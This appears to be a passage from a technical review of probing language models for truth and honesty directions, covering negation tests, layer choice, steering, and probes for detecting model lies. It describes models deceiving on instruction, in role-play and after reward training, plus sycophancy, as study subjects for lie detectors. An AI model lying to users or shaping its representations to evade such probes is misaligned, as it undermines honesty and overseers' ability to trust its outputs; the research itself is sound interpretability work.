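The simplest prompts are labeled statements, such as the true and false sentences that Marks and Tegmark used. The model only reads them and doesn't have to be honest or dishonest itself, so the resulting direction concerns the statements.

To find a direction for honesty, Zou and colleagues paired the same statements with two different instructions. The user's turn was "Pretend you're an honest person making statements about the world", or the same with "a dishonest person", and a statement followed as the model's reply. This controls for topic and wording very well. However, the statements were all true, so the model never had to produce a lie, even when instructed to be dishonest. The direction could reflect an intention to deceive, an expectation that something false will follow, or just the presence of the word "dishonest" in the prompt.

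Varying the instruction helps tell these apart. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) used a language model to write 23 pairs of honest and dishonest system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation). Sixteen pairs covered kinds of deception such as white lies, bluffs and partial truths, and seven were controls about behaviour that isn't deceptive. Another 34 pairs varied the phrasing, for instance by describing the model's identity or role instead of giving an order.

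A third design pairs the same question with a true and a false answer. Zou and colleagues put each answer into a template with a question about how truthful it was, and read the activation just before the model would have replied. In related experiments on whether a scenario was pleasant, leaving out such a template greatly reduced accuracy, so the question seems to make the activation reflect the property. The source of the answers mattered less. Directions from three sets of question–answer pairs reached 57%, 61% and 61% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, averaged over three model sizes. A language model had written the false answers in one of the sets, so they may differ from the true ones in style as well as in truth.

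One can also ask the model about its honesty after it replies. The detector in *Did you lie?* (2026) reads the activation at the model's yes-or-no answer to whether it lied in its last message. Asking instead whether the reply was honest or truthful lowered the median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) only from 0.82 to 0.79.

The fourth approach uses text that the model writes itself. The model answers the same questions under two system prompts, one encouraging a trait and the other discouraging it, and a second model judges the replies. *Persona Matters* (2026) uses 20 questions per trait and keeps a reply only if the judge gives it at least 50 out of 100 both for displaying the intended trait and for coherence. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) keeps a pair if the positive reply scores at least 50 and the negative one scores less, so scores of 51 and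 49 would pass. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) is stricter and requires a gap of at least 50 points. These filters remove cases in which the instruction had no effect, but they can't remove its side effects. If a prompt for kindness also makes replies longer, the longer replies still pass. The system prompt is also still in the context when the activations are recorded.

### Which layer, which token and whose label

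Researchers usually try many layers and keep the one where the direction best separates the two classes or works best for steering. These can be different layers, and the best layer also depends on the property. In one study of Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, a direction for whether the model had information about a subject was clearest around layer 14, but one for the length of the output was clearest at layer 3. Researchers should choose the layer using prompts that are not in the final test, because the best of 32 noisy results will look better than it is.

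By default, researchers often read activations at the last token of the prompt, where the model also predicts its next word. Zou and colleagues compared this token with the tokens of the word "truthfulness" inside their template. When they added a remark in which the user suggested a randomly chosen answer, accuracy on TruthfulQA in the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model fell from 53.9% to 37.9% at the last token, but only from 52.4% to 51.8% at the token "ful". This would make sense if the last token carries more information about the model's upcoming output, including its deference to the user. In the 70-billion-parameter model, "ful" no longer had an advantage. With the remark, accuracy was 58.1% at the last token and 56.6% at "ful".

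For traits such as kindness, *Persona Matters* and *The Assistant Axis* average over all tokens of the reply. This suits behaviour that continues throughout a text, and it reduces the effect of individual words. But the average also includes everything else the replies have in common, such as their vocabulary and format. An activation taken before the reply begins is not affected by the reply's wording, but it can only show what the model is set up to do.

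Labels can come from the facts, the instruction, a judge or the model's own answer. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) uses two of these. When the prompt instructs the model to deceive, the label comes from the instruction. When there is no such instruction, a judging procedure classifies the reply as honest, a fabrication or an omission. A difference between the two resulting directions could therefore come partly from the different labelling methods.

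Two labels may also agree on every example. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) had models play a game in which the prompt states a secret value, 0 or 1. The model should report it truthfully to an ally and give the opposite value to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true value and the answer the model should give are always the same, so a probe trained on these conversations could be a probe for either. With rivals they are opposites. One Gemma model had learned through rewards to lie to rivals every time. Probes trained only on its conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth in conversations with rivals, which means they ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) Probes trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the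 same activations, so the truth could still be decoded from them.

The second group of probes had about twice as much training data, including labelled lies, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. The prompt also stated the value, so the probes may have detected a stored copy of it. Neither limitation affects the logical point, which also applies to averages. If two labels sort the prompts in the same way, μ₊ − μ₋ is the same vector for both. In several of the models that lied, the probe trained on allies ranked the true values correctly in earlier layers and reversed the ranking only in later ones, so the layer can affect which of the two properties such a probe follows.

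### When validity and plausibility overlap

Even a balanced set of prompts may give two directions that overlap, because the model may not represent the two properties separately. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) investigated this in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not either is true. "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; therefore some dogs are cats" is valid, although its conclusion is false. People and language models both tend to misjudge such arguments. In this study, a conclusion is plausible if it is true in the real world, so plausibility here corresponds to truth in the table above.

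The researchers built 1,280 syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. These covered all 64 combinations of premise types, each with true and with false conclusions. They tested ten Qwen and Gemma models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. When Qwen2.5-32B had to answer at once, it recognised every valid argument with a true conclusion but only 61% of those with a false one. It recognised 98% of invalid arguments as invalid when the conclusion was false, but 68% when it was true. The researchers call the average of these two accuracy gaps the content effect. It was 0.348, and would be 0 if the truth of the conclusion made no difference.

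They then built two directions with the difference in means, using activations at the last token before the answer. For validity, they subtracted the average activation for arguments the model classified as invalid from the average for those it classified as valid. For plausibility, they did the same with single statements the model classified as false or true. They grouped prompts by the model's answers, even when those were wrong, because they wanted to describe what the model treated as valid or true. In late layers, adding or subtracting either vector could reverse nearly all of the model's answers on the task used to build that vector.

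In the layers where steering worked well, the plausibility and validity vectors had cosine similarities of roughly 0.5 to 0.64 in the two models the paper covers in most detail. Their similarities to vectors from two other tasks, telling harmful from harmless requests and broader from narrower terms, were between −0.17 and 0.13. Adding the plausibility vector in some late layers reversed most of the model's judgements of validity, and adding the validity vector did the same to its judgements of truth. Nine of the ten models had at least one layer where this worked in more than three quarters of cases. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, a cosine similarity higher by 0.1 was associated with a content effect higher by about 0.06.

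The choice of labels might have produced some of this overlap, but it can't be the main cause. A model that tends to call arguments valid when their conclusions are true will put more true conclusions in the "valid" class, so the validity vector would contain some plausibility even if the model represented the two separately. The reported accuracies for Qwen2.5-32B imply that about two thirds of the test arguments it called valid had true conclusions, against 38% of those it called invalid. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, the content effect nearly vanished in most of them, which made the classes more even, but the similarity of the vectors did not change significantly. Another possibility is that "valid" and "true" both mean something like "yes, that's right", and that the vectors share this verdict. Neither comparison task asks whether something is right, so they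 don't rule this out.

Bertolazzi and colleagues also tried to undo the conflation. They subtracted the average activation on the truth task from that on the validity task, then added 1.5 times the difference to the model's activations while it judged validity. In Qwen2.5-32B the content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072, while accuracy hardly changed (81.6% to 82.2%). But the vector contains every average difference between the two tasks, including the presence of premises and the words allowed as answers, and the researchers chose the layer by its results. The smaller content effect therefore doesn't establish that the vector isolates validity.

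### Separating recall from confabulation

A model asked about a subject it doesn't know may say so, or it may invent an answer, which is called confabulation. In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder (2025) looked for a direction that separates this situation from factual recall. They wrote roughly 1,500 questions in eight categories, such as celebrities, proteins, airports and law. Each category included questions about real things and questions about invented ones, such as the English word "brindish", and they checked by web search that the invented names didn't exist. The prompts included no instruction to lie or to be careful, so the model's responses were spontaneous.

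The researchers took Llama 3 8B's activations at the last token of the prompt and reduced them with a sparse form of principal component analysis, which builds each component from only some of the coordinates. The direction was the difference between the averages for real and invented names in this reduced space. For detection, they trained a classifier in the same kind of space on one category and tested it on the others. Training on celebrities gave 95.8% accuracy on the remaining categories, so the classifier had learned more than the names of famous people. Training on medical questions gave only 51.2%, close to guessing, so the usefulness of the contrast depended on the category of prompts.

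A control experiment kept the names but changed the questions so that answering them required no knowledge of the thing named. A classifier trained on prompts asking for the last letter of a celebrity's name scored 50.3% on the original questions in the other categories. One trained on prompts asking for the name backwards scored 71.2%, which the paper does not explain. One trained on requests for a short biography, which do require such knowledge, scored 94.2%. The direction therefore depends on whether answering requires facts about the thing named, not only on whether the name is familiar.

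The direction may not represent confabulation itself, because the labels record whether the subject exists, not what the model replied. The invented class includes questions to which the model replied that it knew of no such thing, and the "factual" class includes false answers. When asked about Hangzhou's airport, which is real, the model said it handled over 1.5 million passengers a day. That is about 550 million a year, several times the traffic of the world's busiest airport. "A request for facts about something unfamiliar" describes the contrast better.

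Steering still supports a link between the direction and the behaviour. Ardoin and colleagues took the direction from the celebrity questions and applied it to the other categories. Moving activations towards recall made the model invent less and say more often that it did not know. For example, the model had listed symptoms of the non-existent "Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder", but after steering it replied that there was no such disorder. Moderate steering hardly affected its answers about real things, while extreme steering made it deny knowing about them too. The researchers acknowledge that the direction may combine several features, such as an unknown topic and creativity.

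### Building a small honesty set

The following design uses 100 questions and three contexts to find a direction for honesty that is not also a direction for truth.

1. Choose questions that the model answers correctly every time when asked plainly. A false answer later on is then unlikely to be a mistake. For each question, pick one false answer that sounds about as plausible as the true one, such as Sydney for the capital of Australia.
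2. Put each question into an honest context, in which a user wants to know the answer and the system prompt tells the model to give it, and a deceptive context, in which the system prompt tells the model to mislead the same user. Add a quiz context, in which a user who knows the answer asks for a wrong option to put in a quiz. The expected answers are Canberra, Sydney and Sydney.
3. Have the model answer with a letter, and draw the letters at random for each prompt, as Jayabahu did. Otherwise the direction may contain the first letter of the reply.
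4. Write each instruction in several ways, with the same average length and the same number of negations in all contexts. Leave words like "honest" and "lie" out of most versions.
5. Run the model and check its answers. If it fails in one context, remove the question from all three, because removing only the failed prompt would leave the contexts with different topics.
6. Record the last token of each prompt, average within each context and subtract.

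Let h be the contribution of honesty to the activation, t that of being about to give a true answer, and q whatever is peculiar to requests for quiz options. If these contributions simply add up, then

honest − deceptive = h + t

quiz − deceptive = h + q

The first difference is the usual honesty direction, which includes truth (t). In the second, both answers are false, so t cancels. One can reduce q by replacing some of the quizzes with other situations in which a false answer deceives nobody, such as lines for a character in a play. The peculiarities of these situations differ, so they partly cancel in the average.

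One confound remains in both differences, because the model works against the user only in the deceptive context. The direction could therefore represent harm or betrayal. Adding white lies, such as keeping a surprise party secret, would weaken this association, and doing so before averaging is better than correcting the direction afterwards. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) gives a method for removing incidental topic and style from a direction, and reports better steering on four benchmarks. But if every deceptive prompt also harms the user, the labels for deception and harm are identical, and no calculation on those activations can separate the two.

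## Evidence from classifying new statements

A direction that represents truth should also separate true from false statements that were not used to find it. To test this, researchers build a direction or a probe from one set of true and false statements and use it to score another set. A good result rules out only the confounds that the two sets do not share. If true statements contain more familiar word pairs in both sets, a direction that represents familiarity will also score well. The most informative test sets therefore remove the correlation between truth and a suspected confound, and the simplest way to make one is to insert the word "not" into statements.

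### The dispute of 2023

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, gave a language model true and false statements on several topics and recorded its activations at an internal layer for each. They trained a small neural network to predict from these activations whether a statement was true. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler report in *Truth is Universal* (2024) that the network was highly accurate but had been trained only on affirmative statements. Levinstein and Herrmann, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that it failed on negated statements. They concluded that it had learned some feature that accompanies truth in the training data but not elsewhere.

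Negation is a good test because it reverses the truth of a statement while changing few of its words. "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is not in France" both mention Paris and France, so a classifier that responds to the association between the two will label both statements true.

Levinstein and Herrmann also objected that a probe may track whether a statement is commonly believed or verifiable, rather than whether it is true. Testing the probe on negated statements doesn't answer this objection, because a statement such as "Paris is not in Peru" is both true and commonly believed. Marks and Tegmark concede that their data can't separate these properties, because they chose only simple, uncontroversial statements. Separating truth from common belief would require statements about which most people are wrong and the model is right. The objection matters most for researchers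 who hope to use a model's activations to learn its answers to questions that people can't check, as many do.

### Testing with simple statements

Marks and Tegmark wanted statements that their LLaMA-2 models would almost certainly understand, so that a failure would reflect how the models represent truth rather than a gap in their knowledge. One set contains a true and a false statement about which country each large city is in. They sampled the false countries at the same rates as the true ones, so that a sentence ending in "China" is no more likely to be true than any other. Statements in other sets translate a Spanish word or compare two numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". Marks and Tegmark also negated the city and Spanish statements, and joined pairs of city statements with "and" or "or". They added three less tidy sets from other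 researchers, in which some labels are debatable, such as the label of true for "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable".

A direction that separates true statements from false ones might represent how probable the text is rather than whether it is true, since a model trained to predict text has to represent probability. For LLaMA-2-70B, the log probability of a statement correlated with its truth at 0.85 on the city statements and 0.95 on the Spanish ones. The correlations were −0.63 and −0.89 for the negated versions, because the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is still France.

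Marks and Tegmark built a control set of 10,000 texts that state no particular fact. A smaller model generated each text, and the last token was either the one that model rated most likely or the one it rated hundredth most likely. Probes trained on this set could learn about probability but not about truth. They classified the Spanish statements accurately but did worse than chance on sets where true statements tend to be improbable. Probes that failed to transfer would have scored about 50%, so the results below chance suggest that these probes did transfer and kept tracking probability. Probes trained on facts did much better on average, which probability alone can't explain.

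The fact-trained probes use the activation at the full stop that ends each statement. Marks and Tegmark compared the difference in means with logistic regression and contrast-consistent search. Contrast-consistent search, a method by Burns and colleagues, needs no truth labels and looks for a direction along which statements with opposite truth values lie far apart. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes from all three methods classified Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy after training only on comparisons of numbers. The two sets share almost no vocabulary, so a common surface feature is unlikely to explain the result. In the 7-billion-parameter model, probes transferred less well, and the difference in means did worse than the other two methods.

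Training on statements together with their opposites improved transfer. When Marks and Tegmark added negated city statements to the plain ones, most of the gain was on negated Spanish statements, so the probes may only have learned to handle "not". Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" ones also helped, which is stronger evidence that opposites improve transfer because neither set resembles the test sets. Marks and Tegmark suggest that some features, such as a close association between two words, correlate with truth in one set and with falsehood in its opposite, so training on both sets cancels them out. Contrary to this account, the difference in means from plain and negated city statements transferred poorly in the largest model, and Marks and Tegmark could not say why.

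Plots of the activations along their main axes of variation also showed that, in the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements separated in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than", while in the 70-billion-parameter model they separated in the same direction. A similar change occurred across the layers of the smaller model, where plain and negated statements about cities separated in opposite directions in early layers, at right angles around layer 12, and in the same direction in later layers.

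### A direction that flips with negation

These plots left open whether there is one truth direction or a separate one for each kind of statement. Bürger and colleagues propose that there are two directions, and that every statement involves both. They write the activation for a statement as

a ≈ μ + τ g + τ p s

where μ is the average activation for statements on the same topic and of the same form. The number τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector g is a general truth direction, because it contributes in the same way to all true statements. The vector s points from false to true for affirmative statements and from true to false for negated ones. Bürger and colleagues find both vectors by least squares, that is, by minimising the squared distance between the two sides of the equation.

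The equation explains why averages over plain statements can fail. For affirmative statements, the average for true ones minus the average for false ones is 2(g + s). For negated statements it is 2(g − s). The dot product of these two differences is

4(‖g‖² − ‖s‖²)

If g is longer than s, a direction from plain statements will also tend to rank negated ones correctly. If they are equally long, it will do no better than chance, and if s is longer, it will rank them the wrong way round. For example, with g = (1, 0) and s = (0, 1.5), the differences for plain and negated statements are (2, 3) and (2, −3), and their cosine similarity is −0.38. Shortening s to (0, 0.5) raises the similarity to 0.6. Averaging over equal numbers of plain and negated statements cancels s and leaves 2g, which explains why training on opposites helps.

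Bürger and colleagues tested the account on six topics, including chemical symbols, classes of animals and the home countries of inventors, mostly with Llama 3 8B. They left out one topic at a time and estimated g and s from the other five. On the omitted topic, projection on g had an AUROC close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements. Projection on s had an AUROC close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones, as the equation predicts.

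To test whether two directions were enough, they averaged the activations of the true statements and of the false statements separately in each set, then looked for the main axes along which these averages vary. Two axes accounted for over 60% of the variance and nearly coincided with g and s. No third axis stood out when they added German statements and statements containing "and" or "or". They conclude only that truth takes up at least two dimensions, since other kinds of statement might add more.

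In the raw activations, before any averaging, the same two axes accounted for only about 10% of the variance across statements. After Bürger and colleagues removed both directions from the activations, true and false city statements were still separable, but a new direction trained on what was left failed on other topics. The city statements must therefore contain cues to truth that are specific to cities, and a test on more city statements could not have revealed that a probe relied on them.

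### How the result depends on the layer

Bürger and colleagues worked at layer 12 of 32, where true and false statements differed most relative to the variation within each class. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), Poulis, Crovella and Terzi repeated the negation test at every layer of a closely related model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used logistic regression, so their truth directions are the weights of trained classifiers rather than averages over prompts.

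A probe trained on plain city statements was almost perfect on other plain city statements from layer 4 onwards. On the negated statements, however, its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning that the probe ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled both forms well. Tests on plain statements alone would have shown no difference between layer 5 and layer 15.

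Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the truth-related variance lies along g and s. At layer 7 the shares were about 0.10 for g and 0.38 for s. At layer 12 they were about 0.33 each, and after that g's share dominated while s's shrank. If one treats these shares as squared lengths of perpendicular vectors, the equation above gives a cosine similarity between the plain and negated differences of about −0.6 at layer 7 and 0 at layer 12. Marks and Tegmark saw the same sequence, from opposite through perpendicular to aligned, in LLaMA-2-13B. Their plots involve no trained classifier, so the sequence can't be an artifact of logistic regression.

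Poulis and colleagues infer that the two-dimensional picture describes a transitional stage in the model's processing, not a general property of truth directions. This limits the claim of Bürger and colleagues but doesn't contradict their equation, in which the lengths of g and s can vary between layers. It also casts doubt on the common method of choosing the layer that best separates true and false statements, because at that layer a direction from plain statements was of little use for negated ones.

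Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, offer another explanation for the failures on negation: weaker models lack a consistent truth direction. They trained four kinds of probe, including the difference in means, on plain statements about the six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 models. They succeeded on four topics in Llama-2 13B and Llama-3.1 8B, on five in Llama-3.1 70B, and on all six in the version of Llama-3.1 70B trained to follow instructions. The choice of probe hardly mattered in the stronger models. Bao and colleagues therefore argue that Levinstein and Herrmann were wrong to blame the probing method.

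The evidence is weaker than these counts suggest, because Bao and colleagues count any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. They also used only one layer per model, chosen by the same criterion as Bürger and colleagues used. For Llama-3.1 8B that was again layer 12, in the middle of the transition that Poulis and colleagues describe. The failures on two topics may therefore be due more to the layer than to the model. Size and depth could both matter, since Marks and Tegmark saw the directions align as each increased. Whatever the cause, a classifier that fails on negated statements has learned something other than truth, which is Levinstein and Herrmann's narrower conclusion.

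Bao and colleagues ruled out a general concern about probes, that a flexible enough classifier might find a "truth direction" in any high-dimensional data. They gave Llama-3.1 8B random weights and trained the same four probes on statements about animals. The AUROCs on held-out statements fell between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for all four probes with the trained weights.

### Counting, arithmetic and questions

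The statements so far required the model to recall one or two facts. Poulis and colleagues made the task harder in steps, using the same cities and countries. One set contains statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." Another contains equations with one, two or three operations, in which a false result is off by at most 10. Probes for plain, negated and joined city statements became accurate in early to middle layers, while probes for arithmetic and for counting over longer lists became accurate only in late layers.

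At layer 25, a probe trained on plain city statements did well on negated and joined statements but poorly on counting over five cities. Even a probe trained on counting over two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on lists of five. With two cities, the model can compare two facts without counting. In arithmetic, a probe trained on two operations had an AUROC below 0.65 on three operations. However, a probe trained on equations with a single operation transferred well to the plain, negated and joined city statements, with an average AUROC of 0.96.

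The failures on difficult statements are hard to interpret. Poulis and colleagues labelled statements by the facts and did not check whether the model could judge them. If a model can't work out (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) while reading the equation, its activations won't represent whether "= 13" is true, so a probe can't detect it. This alone may explain the weak results on statements with three operations. The explanation is less convincing for counting, where the score of 0.82 indicates that some information about the answer was present. However, longer lists also make longer statements, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not rule out an effect of length.

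The wording around a statement also affects the directions. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, the directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to those found without the question. But transfer from arithmetic to facts improved, to an average AUROC of 1.0 for probes trained on one operation and 0.96 for those trained on two. This may be because the question makes the model prepare a "yes" or "no", which probes for both kinds of statement can use. A shared verdict of this kind may also explain the overlap between validity and plausibility in the work of Bertolazzi and colleagues.

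Bao and colleagues had more success with questions, at least by a looser standard. They trained probes on simple statements and applied them to question-answer pairs from exams in 57 subjects and from a trivia quiz. Accuracy was generally better when the prompt included a few worked examples, and wrong answers in some of these examples made little difference. The probes seem to have judged the last answer rather than the whole text. On the exam questions, the probes trained on statements mostly ranked answers better than probes trained on exam questions, which suggests that using clean training examples can help more than matching the format of the test.

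To see whether such a probe would be useful, Bao and colleagues had Llama-3.1 8B answer each trivia question 20 times and kept only the answers that the probe classed as true. This raised accuracy from 55% to 64%. Their figures imply that the probe kept 93% of the correct answers but removed only about 35% of the wrong ones.

Probes might transfer better when trained on a wider range of data. Poulis and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues (2024), who found that probes trained on one task did not transfer to others, but that transfer improved with training on more than 40 datasets. This result is compatible with either a truth direction that all the tasks share or a direction that combines several narrower ones.

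### When the model itself is lying

In all these tests, the model reads statements that people wrote. Bürger and colleagues also tested their classifiers, which were trained only on simple statements, on the model's own replies. In one scenario, the model plays an estate agent who has to sell a house with a hidden termite problem, and a buyer asks about insects. Each of the 26 scenarios had one version with a reason to lie and one without, and the model replied four times to each version. One of the researchers sorted the 208 replies by hand, which left 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies. The table compares the classifiers' accuracy on these replies with their accuracy on simple statements about topics absent from the training data.

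| Classifier | New topics | Role-play replies |
|---|---|---|
| General truth direction, adjusted for negation | 93.9% | 93.8% |
| Difference in means | 92.2% | 90.5% |
| Logistic regression | 94.6% | 79% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 84.8% | 73% |

The classifier in the first row uses the projection on g together with a second direction that indicates whether the statement is negated, because negated and non-negated statements need slightly different thresholds. AUROC does not reveal this problem because it depends only on the ranking. Logistic regression was the best method on new topics but lost about 16 points on the replies, while the difference in means hardly changed. This fits the argument that correcting for interference in the training data can make a classifier worse on other kinds of data. The test is small, though. Replies to the same scenario resemble each other, and half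 of all replies were too ambiguous or unsuitable to count.

These classifiers detect falsehood, not dishonesty. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) instead used examples of deception, though it also trained a classifier rather than taking an average. Examples of deception usually combine a false reply with a situation that calls for one.

Yang, Chan and colleagues (*Representations in Motion*, October 2026) found signs that being told to lie and actually lying can correspond to different directions. They told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct either to be honest or to lie about whether statements were true, and sorted the runs by whether the model did as instructed. They computed one direction as the difference in means between honest runs and successful lies. Failed lies, in which the model was told to lie but told the truth, looked like successful lies along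 this direction, so it seems to reflect the instruction. Along a second direction, built from successful and failed lies, the failed lies looked like honest runs. A lie detector based on the first direction would flag truthful answers the model gave when told to lie.

Yang and colleagues followed each run from layer to layer along these two directions and one for truth, and used this to train a classifier to distinguish honest runs, successful lies and failed lies. It was right in 90% of cases, and in 77% when the instructions were worded differently from those in its training data (guessing would give 33%). They also used role-play scenarios in which the model had a motive to deceive but was not told to. A classifier trained on instructed lies was right in 68% of these cases, compared with 82% for one trained on the role-play itself, so part of what the first classifier had learned was specific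 to instructed lies.

For their main result, Yang and colleagues computed the truth direction at each layer twice, once under honest instructions and once under instructions to lie. Each direction was the difference in means between true and false statements. The two were roughly parallel in the layers where true and false statements first separate. From about layer 9 they diverged, became perpendicular, and ended up nearly opposite. A probe built from honest runs in a late layer would therefore rank false statements above true ones when the model lies, much as happened with allies and rivals in Jayabahu's game.

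Yang and colleagues describe this as a rotation, in which the model first retrieves the fact and then transforms its representation to suit the instruction. The same measurements could arise without any rotation. Let g again be the part of the activation that distinguishes true statements from false ones, and let u be the part that distinguishes an upcoming answer of "True" from one of "False". An honest model outputs "True" for true statements, so the difference in means is g + u. A lying model outputs "False" for them, so the difference is g − u. As with negation, the dot product of the two differences is ‖g‖² − ‖u‖². If u grows through the layers while g fades, their cosine similarity will fall from near 1 to near −1 even though neither g nor u changes direction. Yang and colleagues also found that changing the activations of a few middle-layer components affected both the answers and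 the rotation, but they do not claim that the rotation causes the lie.

A statistical test supports the pattern well for instructed lying, but the claim that it extends to sycophancy rests on plots. For each wording of the instructions, the test used the largest drop in cosine similarity from any layer in the first half of the model to any layer in the second half. The largest of many differences can be high by chance, so the test compared it with values from shuffled truth labels. For lying, the average drop was 1.45 out of a possible 2, and the shuffled values almost never came close. For sycophancy, where the model had to agree with a user's false opinion, the average was 1.16, but shuffled labels did as well more often than not (p = 0.63). In the control, the model did not know the answers to the questions, so no rotation should occur, but the average of 0.88 was statistically significant.

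### Claims from the news

In *Latent Fact-Checking* (August 2026), Barcelos, Parraga and colleagues tried to detect misinformation with a difference in means. For each claim, they wrote a prompt asking whether it was true or false, labelled the two options with randomly drawn letters, and completed the prompt once with "True" and once with "False". They averaged the difference in activations between the two completions to get what they call the falsehood direction. They then projected the activations of claims without the question onto this direction and trained a small neural network to classify the results.

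Barcelos and colleagues tested eleven models, with 270 million to 12 billion parameters, on three collections of fact-checked claims. LIAR contains short statements by politicians, FACTors contains claims from the reports of 39 fact-checking organisations, and AVeriTeC contains claims with the evidence that fact-checkers found on the web. On LIAR and FACTors, the method was nearly always at least as accurate as asking the same model for a verdict, with the clearest advantage in small models. The results table gives its accuracy as 67% to 79% on FACTors and 61% to 71% on LIAR, but the discussion attributes figures from the higher range to LIAR. On AVeriTeC, its accuracy was 52% to 69%, and the largest models did slightly better when simply asked. Barcelos and colleagues point out that many AVeriTeC claims sound plausible and can be shown to be false only with documents the model has not seen.

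These accuracies are weaker evidence for a truth direction than they appear. Both completions contain the same claim, so the direction contrasts the answers "True" and "False" rather than true and false claims. Projection places every claim on a single line, and the neural network can learn to label either end, or a stretch in the middle, as false. Accuracy above chance therefore shows that a claim's position on the line is related to its label, but not that false claims lie towards the "False" end. The network was also trained on about 200 labelled claims per collection, and may have learned the topics or phrasing that go with falsehood there. Asking the model for a verdict offers much less opportunity for this. Each test set had only 100 claims, so an accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

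Testing a direction on a different collection better shows how general it is. When Barcelos and colleagues applied the direction from AVeriTeC to FACTors, some models lost up to 20% of their accuracy. Between LIAR and FACTors, the loss was usually 5 to 10%, which would reduce a classifier's accuracy from 70% to between 63 and 67%. Guessing would give about 50%.

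## Evidence from changing truth and honesty directions

A probe can classify statements perfectly using information that the model never uses. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, both equal to 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and later layers use only the first. A probe on the second coordinate will always be right, but changing that coordinate won't affect what the model writes.

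Researchers test whether a model uses a direction by adding it to the activations or projecting it out, but both tests can mislead. If later layers use the sum of two coordinates with the same sign, removing one leaves the sign of the sum unchanged, so its direction can seem unnecessary even though the model uses it. Adding a direction can make it seem used when it isn't, because many other vectors would also change the output. If the output depends on the dot product of the activation with some vector β, adding a random vector raises that product half the time. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine of only about 0.016 with β, so its effect is small unless it is very long. A useful experiment therefore compares the direction with random vectors of the same length and checks what else changes.

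### Making a model accept false statements

Marks and Tegmark first searched for the activations in which LLaMA-2-13B represents whether a statement is true. Their prompt contained two statements about cities, labelled "TRUE" and "FALSE", and a third for the model to label, that Chicago is in Canada. They saved the activations from a second version, which replaced Chicago with Toronto to make the statement true. Then they ran the false version many times, each time replacing one activation with its counterpart from the true version, a technique called activation patching. The model shifted towards "TRUE" when they replaced activations at the city's name or at the end of the prompt, where the model prepares its answer. It also shifted when they replaced activations at the last word of the statement or the full stop after it, in a run of layers ending at layer 15. Marks and Tegmark suspected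 that this last group of activations represents whether the statement is true.

To test this, they changed the activations at these positions using directions from other kinds of statement. The new prompt had the same form but was about Spanish words. It labelled "'fruta' means 'goat'" as false and "'carne' means 'meat'" as true, and ended with an unlabelled statement. They added a truth direction if this last statement was false and subtracted it if the statement was true. They then recorded D, the probability of the answer "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE".

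The normalized indirect effect expresses the change in D as a share of the model's usual difference between true and false statements. Let D₊ and D₋ be the averages for true and false statements without intervention, and D₋* the average for false statements with the direction added. Then

NIE(false → true) = (D₋* − D₋) / (D₊ − D₋)

For example, if D₊ is 0.6, D₋ is −0.4 and the intervention raises D₋ to 0.37, the effect is 0.77. A value of 0 means nothing changed, and a value of 1 means the model calls false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. The effect of subtracting the direction from true statements is (D₊* − D₊) / (D₋ − D₊). Values above 1 are possible. The measure doesn't show how many answers changed.

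The first number in each cell below is for false statements that the intervention should make true, and the second is for the reverse.

| Source of the direction | Difference in means, 13B | Logistic regression, 13B | Difference in means, 70B | Logistic regression, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 / 0.90 | 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.58 / 0.89 | 0.55 / 0.99 |
| Cities, plain and negated | 0.85 / 0.97 | 0.33 / 0.52 | 0.81 / 0.95 | 0.61 / 1.00 |
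| "Larger than" | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.28 / 0.27 | 0.67 / 1.01 | 0.61 / 0.96 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 / 0.53 | 0.07 / 0.13 | 0.66 / 1.03 | 0.54 / 1.02 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 / 0.54 | 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.68 / 0.27 | 0.18 / 0.46 |

In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference in means from city statements nearly reversed the model's judgement of statements about Spanish translations, while the logistic regression direction had little effect. Yet the two kinds of probe classified these statements about equally well. Adding "smaller than" number comparisons to "larger than" ones in the training data made the probes more accurate on the Spanish statements but reduced the effect of the difference in means from 0.71 to 0.26.

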